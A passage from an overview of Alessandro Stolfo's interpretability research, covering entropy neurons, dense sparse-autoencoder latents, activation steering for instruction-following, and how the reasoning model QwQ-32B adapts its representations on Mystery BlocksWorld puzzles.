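The next experiment replaced the layer-5 head's output with its average output during repetition. This removed the information about which token comes next, yet the neuron's activation fell only to about 8. The neuron seems to respond mostly to a general signal that a repetition is under way. This explanation is incomplete, because adding the same signal during the first copy did not activate the neurons much. For five of the six neurons, other components in later layers probably pass the signal on.

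Stolfo and colleagues list several limits to their study. It covered only two types of neuron in the last layer, and models probably have other mechanisms for regulating confidence. They had no precise definition of confidence, so they used entropy and distance from token frequencies as rough substitutes. They also studied only next-token prediction, not tasks such as answering questions, where a user would care whether the model's confidence is justified.

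### Later tests of entropy neurons

If the explanation is right, entropy neurons should stop working in a model without LayerNorm. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025), Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues built such models from GPT-2 by replacing LayerNorm's changing divisor with a fixed number, one place at a time, and training the model a little further after each step. Ablating any of the three strongest entropy neurons increased the loss in the original GPT-2 Medium but had no effect in the version without LayerNorm.

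This is strong support, but the extra training itself explains some of the change, because the neurons also became weaker in a control model that had the same amount of extra training but kept LayerNorm. The models without LayerNorm were overconfident, and in GPT-2 Medium average entropy fell from 2.86 to 2.53. Baroni and colleagues think the loss of the entropy neurons alone can't explain a drop this large.

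Entropy neurons don't seem to explain why chat models differ in confidence from their base models. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) reports that these neurons are largely the same, with similar weights, before and after the training that turns a base model into an assistant. However, that comparison is based on weights, and a neuron with unchanged weights can still behave differently if the layers before it have changed.

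Other researchers have followed up the link to copying. In *Context Copying Modulation*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2025) gave models a false statement and then repeated its opening words, as in "Paris is the capital of Italy. Paris is the capital of". The model can copy "Italy", answer "France" from what it learned in training, or say something else. Ablating the entropy neurons made copying more common, and in Phi-1.5 it had a larger effect on the type of answer than 99% of random ablations.

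The changes were small, though. In Phi-1.5, only 0.4% of the answers based on learned knowledge switched to copying, compared with 0.2% with random neurons. Most of the effect was in the "something else" group, where 2.5% switched, compared with 0.3%. Tighidet and colleagues cite figures from 2% to 6.2% for three other models. The models always gave their top-ranked token, and a neuron that only shrank all the logits could not change which token that was. The switches therefore probably come from the neurons' small direct effects and provide little evidence about the LayerNorm mechanism.

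Tighidet and colleagues also raise a problem with how entropy neurons are defined. These neurons first drew attention because of their large weights, but in Llama 3 8B, the neurons that write into the null space have smaller weights than other neurons. Large weights may therefore be a feature of only some models.

*INTRYGUE* (Kuleshova, Volodichev and colleagues, 2026) extends the 2024 finding to a more realistic task, retrieval-augmented generation, where a model answers from documents in its prompt. Developers often use high entropy as a warning that an answer may be made up. Kuleshova and colleagues argue that this works badly here because, when a model copies from a document, its induction heads make it more confident in the right answer but also activate entropy neurons, which make it less confident. Ablating the five strongest induction heads reduced the activity of the entropy neurons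 in all three models they tested, while ablating random heads made almost no difference.

Kuleshova and colleagues then built a detector that multiplies entropy by a measure of how inactive the induction heads are. With Llama-2-7B on one set of questions, the detector scored 0.72 at telling made-up answers from supported ones, compared with 0.65 for entropy alone (0.5 is chance). But the measure of the heads' activity alone scored between 0.67 and 0.73 in the four settings where they tried it. The detector may work mainly because active induction heads are a sign of a good answer, in which case its success is weak evidence about entropy neurons.

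### Dense latents in sparse autoencoders

Single neurons are often hard to interpret, because one neuron may respond to several unrelated things. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are an attempt to find better units. An SAE is a separate network that takes a model's internal values at one point, such as the residual stream *x* after some layer, and computes

f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc), x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec.

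The entries of *f* are the latents. They far outnumber the dimensions of *x*, and the function σ keeps them from going below zero. Training makes the reconstruction *x̂* as close to *x* as possible while allowing only a few latents to be active at once. Each latent has a fixed direction (a column of W_dec) and ideally stands for one recognisable thing, such as the Golden Gate Bridge.

In practice, some latents are active on 10–50% of all tokens and are hard to interpret. Researchers disagreed about whether these dense latents were a by-product of SAE training or reflected something in the language model. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) argue that they reflect something in the model. Stolfo and Xiaoqing Sun of MIT (not the Yucheng Sun of the arithmetic probes) were joint first authors, and Wu was a co-author. The paper appeared at NeurIPS 2025.

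Their main test used the last layer of Gemma 2 2B. They removed the directions of all of an SAE's dense latents from the model's internal values and trained a new SAE on what remained. If training alone produced dense latents, they should have come back, but very few did. When the team instead removed the directions of an equal number of ordinary latents, the new SAE had plenty of dense ones. Longer training didn't get rid of them. This is good evidence that the density comes from the language model. It doesn't show that each dense latent has its own meaning, since an SAE could cover the right set of directions with latents that each mix several signals.

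Dense latents also tend to come in pairs that point in opposite directions, probably because a latent's activation can't be negative. To represent a quantity that can be positive or negative, an SAE needs one latent for each sign, and if the quantity is always present, one of the two is nearly always active. The pattern appeared in GPT-2 as well as Gemma, and in two types of SAE.

Sun and colleagues sorted the dense latents they could interpret into six classes.

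| Class | What the latents track | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Distance from the start of the sentence, paragraph or text | Correlation with that distance |
| Context-binding | The current topic, which differs from text to text | Steering changes what the model writes about |
| Nullspace | Directions that the unembedding matrix almost ignores | Overlap with those directions; for some, an effect on entropy |
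| Alphabet | The first letter of the next token | At least 90 of the 100 most affected tokens share a letter |
| Meaningful-word | Whether the token is a noun, verb, adjective or adverb | Word class predicts activity fairly well in early layers |
| PCA | The direction in which the internal values vary most | Close alignment with that direction |

The context-binding latents are the most unusual, because researchers generally expect a latent to mean the same thing everywhere. One pair seemed to separate facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another. The team pushed the model towards one latent or the other and had a second language model judge which topic the continuation matched. For the pairs that worked best, its verdict was uncertain in 2–5% of cases when its examples came from the same text, and in 53–80% when they came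 from other texts. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that these latents might have a general meaning that is too abstract to recognise.

The nullspace class connects this work to the MATS paper. About 0.4% of the latents in Gemma's last layer overlap strongly with the null space, but they make up 40% of the dense ones. Ablating one of them, latent 14325, lowered the entropy of the model's predictions far more than ablating random latents did. The effect shrank when the team froze the normalisation step, as it had for entropy neurons, so the team had found the same mechanism by a different method. Other latents in this class had almost no effect on entropy, and may instead be related to the tendency of idle attention heads to attend to the first token.

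More than half of the dense latents remain unexplained. In the last layer, the nullspace and alphabet classes account for about 40% and 20% of them, so most of the unexplained ones are probably in earlier layers. Sun and colleagues suspect that some of these are noisy mixtures of ordinary features, which nobody can yet reliably tell apart from truly dense ones. They identified the six classes almost entirely in Gemma 2 2B, using one SAE size per layer. Earlier research on other models supports two of the classes. Gurnee's GPT-2 study found neurons that track position, and the MATS paper found the entropy mechanism. The results also count against attempts to remove dense latents with an extra training penalty, an approach that Sun's co-author Senthooran Rajamanoharan had worked on.

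## Steering at Microsoft Research, reasoning models and latest position

Stolfo spent the summer of 2024 as an intern in the AI Frontiers group at Microsoft Research in Redmond, Washington, where, according to his website, he worked with Besmira Nushi and Eric Horvitz. Until then he had mostly changed models' internal values to find out how the models work, but at Microsoft he used the same kind of intervention to make them follow instructions better.

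The resulting paper, *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models through Activation Steering* (Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues, 2024), covers instructions about an answer's format (such as all lowercase), its length, and words it must include or avoid. A program can check whether an answer complies, so success is easy to measure. Stolfo and colleagues presented the work at ICLR 2025, a major machine-learning conference, and released their code in March 2025.

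### Computing and adding a steering vector

A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to a model's internal values to change its behaviour in a chosen way. To find one for an instruction, the team used pairs of prompts, such as "List some facts about Lionel Messi" and the same request with an instruction to answer in valid JSON, a data format that programs can read. They recorded the residual stream at the last token of each prompt, subtracted one from the other, and averaged the differences over many requests. Averaging removes most of what is specific to Messi, leaving what the instruction adds.

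With *x*ᵢ for the residual stream without the instruction and *x*ᵢ⁺ for the stream with it, at a given layer,

v = (1/N) × Σ (xᵢ⁺ − xᵢ), u = v / ‖v‖.

Dividing *v* by its length, ‖v‖, leaves only its direction, *u*. The team used about 450 examples for each format instruction and 20 for each required or forbidden word.

The next choice is how much of *u* to add. For format instructions, the team measured how far the residual stream extends along *u* on average when the prompt contains the instruction. Call this z̄. On a new prompt, they add just enough to reach it:

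c = z̄ − x · u, x_new = x + c u.

If z̄ were 50 and the stream currently extended 12 along *u*, the method would add 38. If the stream were already at 50, it would add nothing. The team did this in one layer but at every token position, because models tend to drift away from instructions as their answers get longer. (The paper also lists a fixed strength during generation as a limitation. That fits the length experiments, where the team set *c* by hand, better than it fits this formula.)

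To choose the layer, the researchers tried several on separate test prompts and kept the one with the highest accuracy, provided the text stayed readable. They checked readability by using GPT-2, an older model, to measure how predictable each answer was. Extremely predictable text is usually repetitive, so they rejected any setting that produced even one such answer. If no layer passed this check and improved accuracy, they didn't steer.

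When the prompt left out the instruction, the team found no usable layer in Phi-3 for five of the twelve non-language format instructions. These five included JSON, which the paper uses to illustrate the method.

The team also multiplied the vectors by the unembedding matrix to see which tokens they promote. The JSON vector promotes "{" and "json", and the lowercase vector promotes "lower". The vector for answering in Urdu promotes "Islam" and "Pakistan", so it probably encodes concepts associated with the language as well as the language itself.

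### Results on format, length and words

The team tested chat versions of four small models: Phi-3 Mini, Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B. Most prompts came from IFEval, a public test of instruction-following.

When the instruction was removed from 163 format prompts, the models complied about 10% of the time by accident, for instance by writing a sentence without commas. Steering raised this to about 30%, a statistically significant gain in all four models. When the instruction was in the prompt, the models complied 60–90% of the time without steering. Adding the vector noticeably helped two of the four, but Stolfo and colleagues marked only Phi-3's gain as significant.

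For format, writing the instruction worked far better than steering alone, except with instructions about upper and lower case, where steering alone beat the written instruction in Phi-3 and the smaller Gemma. Steering did badly when the instruction had a variable part, such as a particular sentence to end the answer with, because averaging over many examples mixes the different sentences together.

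Length is better suited to steering because it is a matter of degree. The team computed one vector for conciseness from phrases such as "Be concise" and varied its strength. Phi-3's outline of a film plot shrank from 324 words without steering to 81 words at strength 20 and 23 words at strength 40. For prompts that set a maximum of one to five sentences, steering at strength 20 significantly improved compliance with every limit.

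Steering a model towards shorter answers will keep more of them within a maximum length, even if the model gets no better at counting. The test with exact lengths is therefore more informative. For this test, the team computed a separate vector for each number of sentences, and compliance improved significantly for four of the five lengths.

In the experiments with forbidden words, the team first computed vectors from instructions such as "ensure the word does not appear", but many of these vectors, including the one for avoiding "books", promoted the forbidden word. At the last token of the prompt, the model's internal values apparently reflect which word the instruction is about more strongly than the fact that it is forbidden. The team instead computed a vector for *including* the word and subtracted it.

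Subtraction significantly reduced the use of forbidden words in both models tested, Phi-3 and the smaller Gemma, when the prompt contained no instruction. With a written instruction, the reduction was significant only in Gemma. In one case, Phi-3 used "steps" despite an instruction to avoid "step", and steering changed the phrase to "comprehensive guide". Steering also made required words more common, but none of these increases was significant, and the test had only 86 prompts.

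### Costs, combinations and transfer

An answer can obey an instruction and still be poor. To measure quality, the researchers had GPT-4o write up to five yes-or-no questions for each request about what a good answer would contain, then use them to judge the models' answers. The score is the share of questions answered "yes". GPT-4o did not see the format, length or word instruction.

For format, steering without a written instruction lowered the quality score by roughly as much as writing the instruction did, so part of the drop comes from the constraint rather than from steering. For required and forbidden words, the drop was at most about 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. But some answers were much worse than the averages suggest. Steered towards capital letters, Phi-3 began repeating whole sentences in a story. In another answer, it listed Kentucky, Missouri and Mississippi among the thirteen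 colonies that founded the United States. Both examples are from the ten largest drops in Phi-3's scores, and the readability check would not catch the factual error. For forbidden words, stronger steering steadily improved compliance but lowered quality, so a user has to balance the two.

The team also steered Phi-3 to follow two instructions at once, adding each vector at its own layer. Compliance with both instructions improved when the team combined a format instruction with a length instruction, and when it combined an instruction to write in lowercase with one to avoid a word. The team marked only one of the four comparisons as significant and did not test instructions that conflict.

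In another experiment, vectors computed on the chat versions of Gemma 2 worked in the corresponding base models, which have had no instruction training. In the 2-billion-parameter model, they worked better than vectors computed on the base model itself. This suggests that instruction training sharpens a representation the base model can already use.

That transfer was between two versions of the same model. Stolfo then co-authored *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) with Alan Chen, Jack Merullo and Ellie Pavlick. The paper is about transferring features from one language model to another by "stitching", which joins networks with a learned map. In *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific* (2026), Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues tested such transfers on a much larger scale, with 11 models from five families and up to 72 billion parameters. They computed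 a direction that makes one model refuse requests, converted it with a linear map, and added it to another model.

The converted direction had 54% of the effect of the second model's own refusal direction when the map was fitted on ordinary questions. Adding just 16 harmful and 16 harmless prompts to the map's data raised this to 102%. Random directions had at most 1% of the effect. This is strong evidence that steering directions can transfer between quite different models, at least for refusal. Armstrong and colleagues did not test format or length, and their transfers between base and chat models used directions for reading information out, not for steering.

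### Later evidence on steering

Other researchers have been more doubtful about whether steering is reliable. *A Sober Look at Steering Vectors for LLMs* cites a 2024 study that found substantial problems with the robustness of contrastive activation addition, which also computes vectors from paired inputs. It adds that researchers mostly test steering methods on datasets made for them, on which the methods look good. Stolfo's use of IFEval partly answers this criticism, although his team used GPT-4o to separate the requests in IFEval from their instructions.

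More recent work focuses on when to steer and how strongly. In *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2025) argue that most methods treat every input alike and so make the model worse on inputs that needed no steering. Their method steers strongly only when it detects the unwanted behaviour. Stolfo's formula for *c* is somewhat flexible too, since it adds less of the vector when the stream already extends far along it, but it doesn't account for whether an instruction suits the request.

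*Enhancing Instruction Following of LLMs via Activation Steering with Dynamic Rejection* (2026) aims to make models follow instructions better without "oversteering", where emphasis on the instruction makes the rest of the text worse. Its method changes the information that attention has stored about earlier tokens, and adjusts the strength of the steering at each step according to whether the next token still looks plausible. Stolfo's paper had also suggested varying the strength during generation.

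None of this overturns the comparison with prompting in the 2024 experiments. Steering looks most useful when added to a written instruction that a model keeps breaking, or for properties such as length that a user may want to adjust gradually. The models tested were small and are now old, and steering can do little to improve a model that already follows nearly all written instructions. Still, steering has become a recognised branch of interpretability. *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of over 200 papers by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), is organised around the step from finding a mechanism to changing it. It cites Stolfo's 2023 arithmetic study among the methods for finding mechanisms.

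### How a reasoning model adapts to new meanings

Stolfo's next steering experiments tested whether a model's internal representation of a problem improves while it reasons. They appear in *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (February 2026), which he wrote with Dmitrii Kharlapenko, Arthur Conmy, Sachan and Zhijing Jin, his joint first author on the 2022 robustness study.

They studied QwQ-32B, an open model from the Chinese Qwen team that writes out long chains of reasoning before it answers. The task was BlocksWorld, a classic planning puzzle in which the model must rearrange stacked blocks with four actions: pick up, put down, stack and unstack. In Mystery BlocksWorld, the rules are the same but unrelated words replace the familiar ones. "Pick up" might become "attack", and a block on top of another "craves" it. The usual meanings of the words no longer help, so the model has to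 infer what each word means from the rules.

The table gives accuracy on 300 puzzles with four blocks, using the first set of replacement words.

| Model | BlocksWorld | Mystery BlocksWorld | Average length of reasoning on Mystery (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 38% | 0% | 1,479 |
| GPT-4.1 | 92% | 18% | 3,837 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 81% | 8% | 8,500 |
| Llama Nemotron Super 49B | 48% | 19% | 9,200 |
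| QwQ-32B | 96% | 35% | 16,186 |

The last three are reasoning models. Not all of them beat ordinary models such as GPT-4.1 on the mystery version, but QwQ clearly does.

The team made 14 further sets of words. QwQ's accuracy ranged from 5% to 47% across the sets, and was lowest when the new words had a logic of their own, such as "plant" and "harvest". With random strings of letters, QwQ identified the puzzle as BlocksWorld and needed only about 2,000 tokens. Its training data probably included some version of the task, so the team left the random-string set out of the main analysis.

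The researchers tracked the meaning of "attack" by averaging QwQ's residual stream over the word's occurrences within a 100-token window, repeating this every 200 tokens. They then subtracted the average over all the actions to isolate what distinguishes each action from the others. If QwQ learns what the words mean in the puzzle, its representation of "attack", which means "pick up" in one set, should come to resemble that of the word with the same meaning in another set.

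The similarity rose during the reasoning and levelled off after about 7,000 tokens, around the point where QwQ typically stops examining single actions and starts combining them into plans. The representations of different actions also became less alike. The same representations appeared when QwQ solved the ordinary puzzle, so they are not just a response to strange words.

A comparison with QwQ's base model complicates the story. Given the same text that QwQ had written, the base model adapted almost as well, only slightly more slowly. The ability to adapt therefore doesn't come from reasoning training. What that training seems to add is the habit of writing enough text for the adaptation to happen. (Learning from the prompt in this way is called in-context learning. Stolfo also co-authored *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025), led by Tiberiu Musat, about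 how the pattern-copying heads from his MATS work arise.)

### Testing whether the change matters

The representations might change without helping QwQ solve anything. To test this, the team took representations from 40 solved puzzles and put them into the early reasoning on 100 others, between tokens 1,500 and 2,500. Wherever an action or a relation between blocks was mentioned, they replaced the residual stream *h* in one layer with a mixture,

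h′ = ⅔ h + ⅓ v,

where *v* is the refined representation, and rescaled the result to the original length. QwQ then continued from there.

In layer 20 and later, refined representations raised accuracy more than random vectors did. Representations averaged over all the sets of words worked best, which suggests that they capture what an action does in the puzzle rather than which word stands for it. The gain reached 10 percentage points in some cases but was much smaller on average. In the first ten layers, even random vectors helped. The team attributes this to noise weakening the misleading everyday meaning of words like "attack", which fits QwQ's trouble with words that have a logic of their own.

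In a second experiment, the researchers took the model's own values for these words between tokens 2,000 and 4,000 and replaced them with general representations that belong to no particular set of words. As a control, they shuffled these representations so that each word received that of another. QwQ did better with the correct representations than with the shuffled ones. It also stayed reasonably accurate when a single vector replaced all the actions, so it must be able to recover much of the actions' meaning from elsewhere in the text.

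The third experiment subtracted the refined representations. In the layers where the method worked best, accuracy fell 2.9 points further than when shuffled representations were subtracted. The difference is small, and choosing the best layers probably makes it look larger.

The three experiments make it likely that the adaptation helps, but they leave most of QwQ's advantage unexplained. The team studied one model and one kind of puzzle with a fixed list of actions, and could not try many settings on such long texts. They also could not explain why shuffled representations sometimes improved accuracy around layer 30. No one has tested whether a similar adaptation happens in open-ended mathematics, where the relevant concepts can't be listed in advance.

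### Aims and latest position

Stolfo says on his website that he works on the interpretability and reliability of language models. He studies how models represent information and how this shapes their behaviour and errors, and wants to use the results to "make language models better and safer". The error detectors and the steering vectors are his most direct attempts at this so far. He invites ETH students who share this aim to write their theses with him. In July 2025 he gave a talk on his steering work at NEC Labs EU, a corporate research laboratory. He does not state a position on AI risk or governance on his website.

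In October 2025 the site described him as a doctoral student in ETH Zurich's Institute for Machine Learning. The February 2026 paper still gives ETH as his affiliation and credits his doctoral fellowship. His page in the computer science bibliography dblp listed no thesis on 21 March 2026, and there seems to have been no public announcement of a defence or a new post since. He was in the first year of his doctorate in April 2022, so even with the fellowship's optional fifth year, he is probably close to finishing if he hasn't already.
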